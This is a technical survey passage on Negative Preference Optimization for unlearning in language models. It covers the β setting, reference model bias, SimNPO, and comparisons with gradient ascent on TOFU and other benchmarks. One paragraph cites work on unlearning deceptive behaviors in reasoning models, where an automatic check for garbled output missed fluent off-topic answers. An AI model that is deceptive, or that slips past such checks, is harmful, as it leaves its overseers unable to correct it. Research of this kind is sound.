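Whether a real run gets this far depends on how quickly R falls, and R falls faster for long answers because every token contributes to it. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), the answers were about 500 tokens long and β was 0.1. The NPO loss started at 13.86, was still between 11 and 14 at steps 2 and 3, and was below 0.0005 at every logged step from step 50 on. For a single answer, a loss that low means that R is below −106 and W is below 0.00005. The NPO run was therefore effectively training only on its retain loss for the last 450 of its 500 steps. The same β could be too small to matter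 for a one-word answer.

### Values in use

Zhang and colleagues give β = 0.1 for their DPO and KTO runs on TOFU but no value for NPO. They probably used 0.1 for NPO too, since Zhou and colleagues call it the default. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues chose β by grid search, and the best values were much larger.

Later papers vary widely in how they set β. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which presents a shared framework for comparing unlearning methods, searches over several values, as do *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026). *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a single value and describes it as the original paper's default, although Zhang and colleagues state no default. Some of the papers in the table also use MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and the Harry Potter books, or WMDP, a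 benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge.

| Source | Task and model | β |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated classification, forget and retain inputs with different averages | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated classification, both sets of inputs from the same distribution | 10 |
| Fan and colleagues | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | Search from 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | Search from 0.05 to 7.5 |
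| Fan and colleagues | Simulated state sequences, small GPT-2 | 0.2 and 1 |
| *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* | TOFU, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B | 0.5 |
| *OpenUnlearning* | TOFU | 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* | TOFU, MUSE and WMDP | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| *UnlearningSoup* | TOFU, MUSE and WMDP | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning* | Models that process both images and text | 0.9 |

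(The search on WMDP covered both NPO and SimNPO, a variant by Fan and colleagues that needs a larger β, so its upper end may not have been meant for NPO.)

### What happens when only β changes

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports the widest test, with ten values of β from 0.05 to 10 on TOFU. After each run, the researchers mixed the unlearned model's parameters with the original ones until the model had regained nearly all of its performance on other data. They then measured extraction strength, a score for how easily the original answers can still be recovered from the model, so a lower score means more complete removal. For Llama-2-7B, half of the values gave these scores on the forget set:

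| β | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

No single β was best on every task. The smallest value removed the most on the 1% task, and the largest values removed the most on the 10% task. The length of the runs may explain this. Every run made five passes through the forget set in batches of 16, which is about 13 steps on the 1% task and 125 on the 10% task. A small β limits NPO too little in a long run, so the mixing has more damage to undo and brings back more of the forgotten answers. But the 5% task shows no clear trend, and with Phi-1.5 on the 10% task, little of the removal remained after the mixing at any β. Scores in that case ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.48 before unlearning.

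*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* also varied β, on two reasoning models, QwQ and R1. NPO removed too little at one end of the range and made the output degenerate at the other, and the point where the output degenerated differed between the models. A setting equivalent to a β of about 0.008 on whole answers gave coherent, direct answers on QwQ. On R1, the same setting produced fluent text that didn't answer the question, and an automatic check for garbled output failed to catch it.

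### Why β needs tuning together with other settings

In the straight-line model, where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, changing β at a fixed learning rate also changes how far the model moves. By t = 10, the drift is 7.9 with β = 0.1 and 2.9 with β = 1. If the model with β = 0.1 forgets more, that is little evidence about which β is better, because the model with β = 1 may need more training.

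A higher learning rate can't always make up for the slower drift at a larger β. With β = 1, a drift of 7.9 takes until about t = 1,380. To reach that in 100 steps, the learning rate would have to rise from 0.1 to 13.8. But W is 1 at the first step for any β, so that step would move the model by 13.8, well past the target of 7.9. Keeping the old learning rate and taking 138 times as many steps would work, but it would use 138 times as much compute.

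In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues used grid search to select learning rates of 0.005 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 10, so the rate rose in proportion to β. The rate of 0.05 is 500 times the one they used for gradient ascent on the same task, where a higher rate would have made training unstable.

The weight λ on the retain loss matters because it can decide where forgetting stops. Suppose the retain loss pulls a forget answer's probability back up with a constant strength of λk, measured relative to GA's push. Forgetting then stops where W = λk, which gives

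R = (1/β) log(λk/(2 − λk))

With β = 0.1 and λk = 0.1, the stopping depth is −29.4. Doubling β halves it to −14.7, and changing λ alone would require a λ about 3.7 times as large to get the same result. Many pairs of β and λ therefore give the same depth, and a search over only one of them can miss better combinations. This calculation treats the pull as constant. In practice it grows as the retained answers get worse, but it still has to balance a push that depends on β.

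On TOFU's 10% task, Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout, while forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and was lower at 5. They suggest that at 5 the NPO term was too small relative to the retain term. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the combined gradient, so a larger retain weight reduces the NPO term's share of each step. The best weight would probably differ with another β.

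Several recent comparisons tune β together with the learning rate, the retain weight or both. *OpenUnlearning* lists three values of each for NPO, which makes 27 combinations. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tunes β and the learning rate on every benchmark, and adds the retain weight on TOFU and WMDP. Fan and colleagues searched over β and the retain weight on TOFU, with the learning rate fixed at 10^−5, and over β and the learning rate on WMDP, with the retain weight fixed at 5.

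## How the reference model spreads the effort unevenly

For a given β, NPO's weight W falls to 0.1 at the same log-ratio for every forget answer, but some answers need a larger reduction in probability than others. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.9 each. If the retrained model would give the first a probability of 0.01, training should make it 90 times less probable. If the retrained model could still guess the second with probability 0.45, training only needs to halve its probability. The NPO loss depends on the reference model's probability but not the retrained model's, so it treats the two answers alike.

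Fan and colleagues call this problem reference model bias in *Simplicity Prevails* (NeurIPS 2025). Three of them, Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and Song Mei, also wrote the original NPO paper. They blame the bias for two faults: early in training, W is close to 1 for nearly every answer, and NPO then spends too much effort on answers that are easy to forget and too little on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that more distance from the reference model is not always better. On TOFU's 10% task, the KL divergence on the forget set grew very large under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. They preferred the moderate level because the model then writes fluent but incorrect answers. But the forget loss does not tie that level to the retrained model, and forget data alone may not be enough to find the right level. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*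 (2026) gives a bound on how closely unlearning without retain data can match retraining. According to this bound, matching the retrained model gets harder as its behavior depends more on the retained data.

### A loss without the reference model

Simply deleting π_ref from W would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead replaced NPO's log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token, an idea from simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, their loss, SimNPO, is

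L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + p̄^β), with p̄ = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|)

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (The full loss also has a margin, which they normally set to zero.) The gradient is gradient ascent's gradient multiplied by

W′ = (1/|y|) × 2p̄^β/(1 + p̄^β)

*LACUNA* (2026) points out that this weight depends on the answer's current probability, whereas NPO's weight depends on the ratio of that probability to the reference model's.

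SimNPO's loss can't fall below zero either, and it approaches zero only as p̄ does, so this lower bound can't explain any difference between SimNPO and NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also notes the bound, but attributes SimNPO's poor utility in its tests to the lack of a term that keeps the model near its starting point. NPO has no such term either, since its reference model only scales each example's gradient.

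### Weights in the first epoch

Fan and colleagues measured W for individual answers in TOFU's 5% task. During the first epoch (the first pass through the forget set), the weights varied widely, but most were close to 1. Model utility also fell more in the early epochs under NPO than under SimNPO. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO behaves like gradient ascent during this period and damages the model before W shrinks enough to prevent it.

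W starts at 1, so some such period is unavoidable, but it can be short. On the same task with Llama-2-7B, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) found that the average weight dropped to about zero soon after the first epoch. That paper searched over values of β from 1 upward, while Fan and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.2, where W takes longer to fall. They also raised the learning rate linearly over the first epoch, so at the same W, plain gradient descent would move the model only about half as far in that epoch as in one at the full rate.

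The comparison with SimNPO does not isolate the effect of W either. Before unlearning, the model gave the tokens of the TOFU forget answers an average probability of about 0.99. With β = 2.5, the middle of the range that Fan and colleagues searched for SimNPO on this task, the factor 2p̄^β/(1 + p̄^β) starts at 0.987. SimNPO therefore also starts close to its maximum weight, and its first gradient differs from NPO's mainly because it is divided by |y|. For a 50-token answer, it is about a fiftieth as large.

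Fan and colleagues partly compensated by searching over smaller retain weights for SimNPO, from 0.05 to 0.25 instead of 0.5 to 1.5. Relative to the retain loss, SimNPO's initial push on a 50-token answer is still 7.6 times weaker than NPO's at the midpoints of these ranges. This difference alone could explain a smaller early drop in utility.

The SimNPO ablation suggests that dividing by answer length matters a great deal. As β goes to zero, SimNPO turns into gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length, and the weight no longer shrinks. When both methods were combined with a retain loss, this version still had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent.

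### Short and long answers

R sums over tokens, so it equals −|y|δ when the token log-probabilities have fallen by δ on average. W reaches 0.1, at R = −2.94/β, when

δ = 2.94/(β|y|)

A long answer thus reaches the slowdown after a small change in each token. It also gets there sooner, because its gradient adds up more token terms. Fan and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate solution. Let a be the answer's average log-probability per token. They assume that a is linear in the parameters, that its gradient has about the same size for every answer, and that the reference model gave the answer a probability close to 1. They also treat each answer separately and replace W with 2e^(βR), which is twice the true weight at the start. This gives

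da/dt = −2|y| e^(β|y|a)

a(t) = −(1/(β|y|)) log(1 + 2β|y|²t)

They conclude from this that NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones. This is correct at the start, when a is close to −2|y|t, but the factor 1/(β|y|) in front of the logarithm later reverses the order. With β = 0.1, the average log-probability at t = 0.01 has fallen by 0.36 for a 50-token answer and 0.18 for a 10-token answer. By t = 1, it has fallen by 1.2 for the 50-token answer and 3.0 for the 10-token answer.

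The same reversal shows up in the time that the formula gives for halving the average token probability, (2^(β|y|) − 1)/(2β|y|²). For β = 0.1:

| Tokens in the answer | Average drop per token when W = 0.1 | How much less probable each token is then | Time to halve the average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 361 times | 0.083 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 19 times | 0.050 |
| 23 | 1.3 | 3.6 times | 0.037 |
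| 50 | 0.59 | 1.8 times | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 1.3 times | 0.51 |

Longer answers are faster to unlearn only up to about 23 tokens, and a 100-token answer takes ten times as long as a 10-token one. Fan and colleagues' estimate of the number of steps does not show this because it assumes that β|y| is small. The original TOFU answers they print as examples have roughly 12 to 30 words, so some real answers are probably shorter than 23 tokens and others longer.

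To test the effect of length, Fan and colleagues split the answers of the 5% task into a shorter and a longer half. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer, both far above the 0.05 threshold. With 100 answers in each half, the largest gap between the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned and retrained models was about 0.11 for the shorter half and 0.09 for the longer, a difference of two answers in a hundred. Fan and colleagues read the lower score as too little forgetting of short answers, but too much forgetting would also lower it. For a long unlearning run, their formula would predict that short answers fall further per token.

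A relearning test further supports their reading. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on either the shortest fifth of the forget answers or a random fifth. The shortest answers undid more of NPO's forgetting than the random ones did, even though they contain less text to learn from. SimNPO's forgetting was robust to both.

### Strongly and weakly memorized answers

The evidence on memorization is stronger. Fan and colleagues divided the 200 question-answer pairs of the 5% task into two halves and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set plus only one half. They then used NPO and SimNPO to make the model forget both halves. The model had therefore never trained on the "weakly memorized" half.

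| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, half in the training data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, half never trained on | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

A score that rounds to 0.00 means a largest gap of at least 0.25 with 100 answers, while 0.70 means about 0.10. This is a real difference, unlike the one between short and long answers. (The low starting score on the unseen half suggests that training on the other half had changed the model's answers there too.)

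Fan and colleagues explain the result by the reference probability. The model memorized one half strongly, so π_ref is high there, and they argue that a high π_ref in the denominator of W makes W small. In *CALIBURN*, Yang and colleagues repeat the argument, writing that a high π_ref produces a weak penalty where unlearning is most needed. But W starts at 1 for both halves and falls only when an answer's own ratio falls. A high starting probability does not make the ratio fall faster. In a softmax classifier it makes the ratio fall more slowly, because the push on the correct token's logit is W(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 1. NPO would therefore keep a higher weight on the memorized answers at first.

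A better explanation is that the same ratio leaves the two halves at different probabilities. On the ordinary 5% task, the retrained model gave the forget answers an average token probability of about 0.15. For a 20-token answer memorized at 0.99 per token to reach 0.15, its log-ratio must fall to −38, and with β = 0.1 its W is only 0.045 by then. An answer that the model never trained on is already near 0.15 and needs almost no forgetting, but NPO pushes it with the full weight of 1. If both answers reach the same ratio, the memorized one may still be well above the retrained level while the other is far below it.

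The factor 1 − p makes the imbalance worse. If every token has the average probability, the first push on each correct token's logit, leaving out SimNPO's division by length, is:

| Answer | Average token probability | NPO | SimNPO, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Never trained on | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.015 |

At the start, NPO pushes 85 times as hard on the answer that doesn't need to be forgotten. Gradient ascent does the same, since NPO's weight W is still 1. SimNPO removes most of the difference because its weight is already small for an improbable answer. On this account, the imbalance is already present in gradient ascent, and the reference model mainly fails to correct it.

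NPO can work even when the model has strongly memorized the answers. Its forget quality was 0.79 when the model had trained on the whole forget set. NPO struggles when one run has to handle answers that need very different amounts of forgetting.

Methods other than NPO also forget unevenly. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reviews earlier research in which approximate unlearning methods generally did worse on highly memorized examples. *FaLW* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones and found that SalUn, which does not use NPO's loss, forgot some classes too much and others too little. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) attributes such differences partly to where a model stores an example. Hard examples relied on longer pathways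 through the model's later layers, and the division into easy and hard examples stayed stable across unlearning methods. Removing the reference model would not change that part of the difficulty.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports the opposite finding, that forget-set loss rose faster under a simple negative-gradient method in models that had memorized more. This need not contradict the other results, because a memorized example can lose probability quickly and still need a larger total drop to match retraining.

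### A test with Markov chains

Length and memorization are hard to vary separately in language data, so Fan and colleagues also built an artificial task. It used sequences generated by Markov chains with ten states, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Retain sequences mostly moved among states 1, 2 and 3. One group of forget sequences mostly used states 4, 5 and 6, and another used 7, 8 and 9. A chain in its usual states had a total probability of 0.2 of jumping to one of the other seven. They trained a small four-layer GPT-2 model on 80% of 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, then ran NPO or SimNPO on the forget data for 50 steps.

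The paper measures forgetting by the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the model's predictions on forget sequences, and damage by the same divergence on retain sequences. It treats a higher divergence on forget data as better, although any divergence above the retrained model's is excessive forgetting.

For the length test, sequences in the first forget group had 20 states and those in the second had 5. NPO did more damage to the retain predictions than SimNPO by the time it brought the short sequences to the retrained model's divergence of 0.44. The weights at that point can be estimated from the chains. If the original model had learned the true probabilities, a divergence of 0.44 means that log-probability fell by an average of 0.44 per state, so R is about −2.2 for a short sequence and −8.8 for a long one with the same drop per state. At the β of 0.2 used for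 NPO, W is then 0.78 for the short sequence and 0.29 for the long one. Despite its smaller weight, the long sequence still gets about 1.5 times the total push because its gradient has four times as many terms.

In the memorization test, both groups had 20 states per sequence, and the original training left out the second group. NPO showed a larger gap between the two groups than SimNPO at the same level of damage to the retain predictions. NPO used β = 1, so W on a memorized sequence would fall to 0.1 after an average drop of 0.15 per state, a third of the way to 0.44, and to 0.0003 at 0.44. The unseen sequences were already near the retrained level at the start, when W is 1.

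SimNPO avoids this mismatch because it gives equal weight to any two sequences of the same length and current probability, regardless of the probability the reference model gave them. That works well in the Markov task, where the retrained model gives both groups about equally low probabilities. With real answers, the retrained model's probabilities vary more. It might give "Yes" a probability of 0.5 as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and an invented author's name almost none. If the model being unlearned gives both one-token answers a probability of 0.5, SimNPO weights them equally, although the name's probability should fall almost to zero and that of "Yes" should stay the same.

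## Is it more than gradient ascent stopped in time?

NPO's updates shrink as training goes on, but so would gradient ascent's if its learning rate fell. If that were the only difference, stopping gradient ascent at the right moment would give the same result. Showing that NPO does more requires comparing how much each method has damaged the model at the same level of forgetting.

### One path at two speeds

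Take a single forget example and gradient flow. Gradient ascent (GA) moves the parameters according to dθ/dt = −∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), and NPO according to

dθ/dt = −W ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)

Let τ be the accumulated weight, the integral of W from 0 to t. Since dτ/dt = W, dividing by W gives

dθ/dτ = −∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)

which is GA's equation with τ in place of t. Both methods start from the reference model, so NPO at time t has exactly the parameters that GA had at time τ. W is always positive, so NPO never turns back or leaves the path. In the straight-line model with β = 0.1, NPO at t = 10,000 is the GA model from t = 76.

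GA and NPO also do the same damage at the same drift. For the retained question from the discussion of bounded losses, the log-odds start at 4 and fall by 0.2 per unit of drift, so the probability reaches 50% at a drift of 20. By then, the forget answer has become about 500 million times less probable. GA reaches this drift at t = 20 and NPO at t = 42.

The argument also covers many examples if their weights stay equal. The drift theorem compares the two methods after the same number of steps, so it shows that NPO is slower but not that it gives a better trade-off. At equal forgetting, an advantage can only come from weights that differ between examples or from the balance with a retain loss. (With finite steps, large updates can also make the paths differ.)

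### When the weights differ

Suppose two forget answers, A and B, depend on separate directions in parameter space. One unit of movement lowers A's log-probability by 1 and B's by 2, perhaps because B is longer. The training loss is the sum of the two answers' losses. GA moves twice as fast in B's direction, so B's log-probability falls four times as fast as A's. When A's log-ratio reaches −10, the methods have arrived at different places:

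| Method | R of answer A | R of answer B | Distance moved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −10 | −40 | 22.4 | 10 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | −10 | −22.6 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| NPO, β = 1 | −10 | −11.4 | 11.5 | About 11,000 |

Gradient ascent (GA) can't match the results in the second or third row at any stopping time. If it stops early enough to preserve B, it leaves A mostly intact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) in effect stops each answer separately, which takes only about a third more time with β = 0.1.

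This helps if both answers need to fall by about the same factor. If B's probability falls by a much larger factor than A's between the starting model and the retrained one, the GA row could be better. NPO evens out the log-ratios whether or not they should be equal, the weakness that Fan and colleagues call reference model bias.

### The balance with a retain loss

With a retain loss L_R of weight λ, NPO's update direction for one forget example is the negative of

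W ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) + λ∇_θ L_R = W × (∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) + (λ/W)∇_θ L_R)

So NPO follows the path of GA with a retain weight of λ/W, which rises as forgetting proceeds. When W reaches 0.1, the effective retain weight is ten times its initial value. GA with a fixed retain weight generally takes a different path, but GA with a suitable weight schedule would take the same one.

For the retained question above with λ = 10, the push and the pull balance at these points:

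| Method | Drift at which training stops | Probability of the retained answer |
|---|---|---|
| GA, λ = 10 | 20 | 50% |
| NPO, β = 0.1, λ = 10 | 13.3 | 79% |
| GA, λ = 24 | 13.3 | 79% |

At the same retain weight λ, NPO preserves more than gradient ascent (GA) but also forgets less. Raising GA's λ to 24 gives the same model as NPO, so comparing them at a single λ is weak evidence of which method is better.

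Yin and colleagues point out that a retain loss gives GA the stationary point it otherwise lacks, but this works only if the retain loss's pull becomes strong enough. If the pull is constant and weaker than GA's push, the probability of the forget answer keeps falling, and if it is stronger, the probability never falls. NPO stops where W equals the pull, so it can hold an answer at an intermediate probability, which GA with a fixed weight cannot do.

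### The synthetic classification test

Zhang and colleagues designed their simulation to make the trade-off visible. Each input has 16 coordinates with random noise of standard deviation 1. The forget inputs center on α in every coordinate and the retain inputs on −α. The labels follow opposite rules in the two sets, and about 70% of the forget labels are 1, compared with about 30% of the retain labels.

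Zhang and colleagues scored a model by its KL divergence from the retrained model, measured separately on the forget and retain data. A perfect model would score zero on both. Plotting one divergence against the other removes time from the comparison, so two methods that follow the same path at different speeds produce the same curve. The researchers note that the learning rate mostly affects how many steps a method needs and is less likely to change these curves.

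With α = 1, the centers of the two sets are 8 units apart and the inputs barely overlap. Unlearning starts at a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02. Every method except one that trains on random labels brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. Averaged over five runs, NPO with a retain loss had the best curve. NPO also beat GA when neither used a retain loss.

The comparison without a retain loss is more informative because it leaves differing weights as the main explanation. The weights could differ considerably in this test. About 30% of the forget examples have label 0, and lowering the probability of label 1 on similar inputs makes label 0 more probable for them. The weight W for these examples can rise above 1 while it falls for the others.

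NPO's advantage over GA with a retain loss is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used a retain weight of 1 for both methods without tuning it, but they did tune β for NPO. Only NPO therefore had a tuned setting that affects the balance between forgetting and retention.

With α = 0, the forget and retain inputs come from the same distribution, so the two distances are equal and there is no trade-off to plot. The methods can then be compared only by the smallest distance each reaches from the retrained model. NPO with a retain loss got closest here too.

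### Which examples keep a high weight

In a language model, the gradients themselves show whether W favors the right examples. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (ICLR 2025) introduces the G-effect, short for gradient effect. Let L_u be the unlearning loss and 𝓡 the ordinary prediction loss on some set of data. A small step of size η against ∇L_u changes 𝓡 by about

−η × (∇𝓡 · ∇L_u)

and the dot product in brackets is the G-effect. When it is negative, the step makes predictions on that data worse. A good unlearning step therefore has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or above on the retain set.

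On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, GA's G-effect on the forget set went from about zero to −350,000, and its G-effect on the retain set followed a similar course. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. Before step 20, the effect on the forget set could exceed the harm to the retain set, so even plain GA had a period when stopping would have been worthwhile.

NPO's G-effects were much smaller on both sets. A weight shared by all examples would shrink both effects in proportion, so their ratio is more relevant to the question than their size. With β = 1 or 2, the forgetting clearly outweighed the harm. As β decreased, both effects grew and the difference between them narrowed, as expected if NPO is turning into GA.

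The G-effect of NPO is the average of each example's GA effect multiplied by its weight W, so the researchers could check which examples had high weights. At steps 5, 10 and 15, they sorted the examples into five groups by weight. Examples with high weights tended to do little harm to the retain set, which the researchers take as evidence that W does more than stop training early. But the same examples also contributed less to forgetting.

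Both findings could have the same cause. Training on an example with a small gradient changes the model little, so it causes little harm and little forgetting. The example's probability also falls slowly, which keeps its W high, as happens with answer A in the two-answer calculation. W may therefore sort examples mainly by gradient size, without identifying those that are harmless to forget.

The sorting was also unreliable. Some examples that would have produced much forgetting with almost no harm had low weights. With β = 1, some very harmful examples had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and with β = 2 similar examples had weights between 0.6 and 0.8. Lower values of β separated the groups less clearly. At β = 0.1, W stays near 1 for longer, so NPO has less opportunity to treat examples differently. The errors were more common early in training.

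### Stopping each token separately

The same paper tests a simpler rule, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which uses no reference model and multiplies each token's GA term by a power of the token's current probability. On the 5% task the power was 5, so a token whose probability has fallen to 0.5 has a weight of about 0.03. The paper describes this as a form of early stopping. Unlike ending the whole run, WGA stops each token at a different time, so it can also reach models that GA never passes through.

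These are the extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B. All the methods also had a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. Lower is better on the forget set and higher on the retain set.

| Method | 5% task, forget | 5% task, retain | 10% task, forget | 10% task, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
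| NPO with a separate weight for each token | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| WGA | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

WGA removed more than NPO and preserved far more, so a rule based only on current probabilities can work better than NPO's weight. Giving NPO a separate weight for each token closed most of the gap, which suggests that NPO's single weight per answer is too coarse. Measured by forget quality, however, NPO was closer to the retrained model than WGA on both tasks, although both methods scored far below the 0.05 threshold.

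### Comparisons at equal retention or equal forgetting

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* makes the models' retention roughly equal before comparing what they have forgotten. It mixes each model's parameters with the original ones, as in the test of ten β values, to restore at least 90% of the original extraction strength on retained data (95% for the smaller Phi-1.5). The most relevant pair is NPO and GA with the same kind of penalty on changed predictions, each with a tuned penalty weight. The paper also tried limiting the number of updates for GA with the penalty. The extraction strengths on the forget set, where lower is better, were:

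| Model and task | Before unlearning | NPO | GA with penalty | GA with penalty, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

GA with early stopping beat NPO in four of the six cases, including all three with the larger model. This is fairly direct but not decisive evidence against a general advantage for NPO at equal retention, since NPO had no corresponding search over the number of updates, and mixing parameters is not the same as going back along the training path. The matching was also less exact for Phi-1.5. On its 10% task, NPO had slightly lower retention than GA with the penalty, which accounts for some of NPO's lead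 there.

Zhao and colleagues compared methods at nearly equal levels of forgetting. They removed one digit class from their handwritten-digit classifier using several methods, including GA and NPO, each with a retain loss. The four iterative methods ended with forget losses between 4.37 and 4.40 and no correct answers on the forgotten class. They then measured the typical difference between each model's logits and those of the retrained model. On the retain set, it was 0.031 for GA and 0.025 for NPO. On the forget set, it was 0.038 for GA and 0.032 for NPO. The gaps between GA and NPO are small compared with the variation between runs. When the forget set was a random sample of images, the two methods had the same averages to three decimal places.

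Their explanation is that at β = 0.1 NPO's weights stayed nearly uniform, so NPO behaved like GA with a different balance between forgetting and retaining. SimNPO did much better at removing a class, with a difference of 0.009 on both sets. At β = 2.5, its average weight had fallen to about 0.0001, which practically switched off the forget term and left the model close to the retrained one. Swapping the two methods' values of β swapped their behavior. In this test, how soon the forget term faded mattered more than whether the loss had a reference model.

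### An easier stopping time

Even where NPO follows GA's path exactly, its lower speed is useful. Suppose the unlearned model is acceptable while the forget answer's log-ratio is between −10 and −30. In the straight-line model, GA is in this range from t = 10 to t = 30. NPO with β = 0.1 is in it from t = 13.6 to t = 110, almost five times as long, so someone who has to guess when to stop is much more likely to get it right with NPO.

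Zhang and colleagues make this argument for NPO on TOFU, where GA can perform best after only a few updates and the right stopping time is "highly instance-dependent". However, NPO requires choosing β instead of a stopping time.

Results at several learning rates in *Unlearning That Lasts* show the difference in a language model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini. The forget and neighbor columns give scores on fill-in-the-blank questions about the forgotten material and about related material that the model should keep:

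| Method | Learning rate | Forget | Neighbor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 91.0 | 59.6 | 37.6 |
| GA | 0.00000003 | 73.3 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| GA | 0.00000007 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.000002 | 83.7 | 53.2 | 34.7 |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 64.5 | 42.0 | 34.1 |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 32.8 |

At the lowest GA learning rate and the middle NPO rate, the neighbor and reasoning scores are almost the same, and NPO has forgotten somewhat more. The methods differ more in how sharply their scores change with the learning rate. Raising GA's rate by a factor of 2.3 took the model from mild forgetting to collapse, while a fivefold increase for NPO changed its scores gradually. None of these NPO runs forgot nearly as much as the second GA run, so the table doesn't show how NPO would behave with that much forgetting.

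*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that NPO and all its other baselines were highly sensitive to the learning rate, and that tuning them to avoid both negligible forgetting and collapse took extensive effort. Its final NPO learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00004.

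## Which assumptions of the proof fail in a language model

It is easier to guess when to stop NPO because its drift slows down, but the proof covers only a special case. Zhang and colleagues assume a linear classifier, nearly orthogonal forget inputs, plain gradient descent and no retain loss. A typical unlearning run on a language model breaks all four assumptions. When texts overlap, the drift still grows logarithmically, but this protects the model less. The usual optimizer can make the drift grow linearly again, and a retain loss mostly helps NPO.

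### Overlap between forget and retain data

In the linear classifier, every update is a weighted sum of the forget inputs. With all the labels flipped to 1, as in the proof, the parameters after t steps are

θ = θ_init − (a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + …)

where a_i is η/n_f times the sum of W_i(1 − p_i) over the steps so far. The logit of a retained input x′ has therefore changed by

−(a_1⟨x_1, x′⟩ + a_2⟨x_2, x′⟩ + …)

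The theorem limits the coefficients a_i but not the overlaps ⟨x_i, x′⟩. Suppose there are 20 orthogonal forget inputs of length 1, and x′ has an overlap of 0.05 with each. Since 20 × 0.05 = 1, the retained logit falls as far as each forget logit. If the retained answer starts at log-odds of 4, a probability of 98%, it reaches 50% when the forget answers' log-odds have fallen by 4. In the straight-line model, this takes time 4 under gradient ascent (GA), 4.5 under NPO with β = 0.1, and 29 under NPO with β = 1. The retained answer then keeps losing probability in all three cases, so NPO's slower drift delays the damage but does not prevent it, and the delay is short with β = 0.1.

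Overlap among the forget examples matters less, although the theorem assumes there is none. The 20 questions about one TOFU author share a name and many facts, so their inputs are far from orthogonal. If all the forget inputs and labels were identical, the set would behave like one example whose log-odds fall n_f times faster at first but still logarithmically in the long run.

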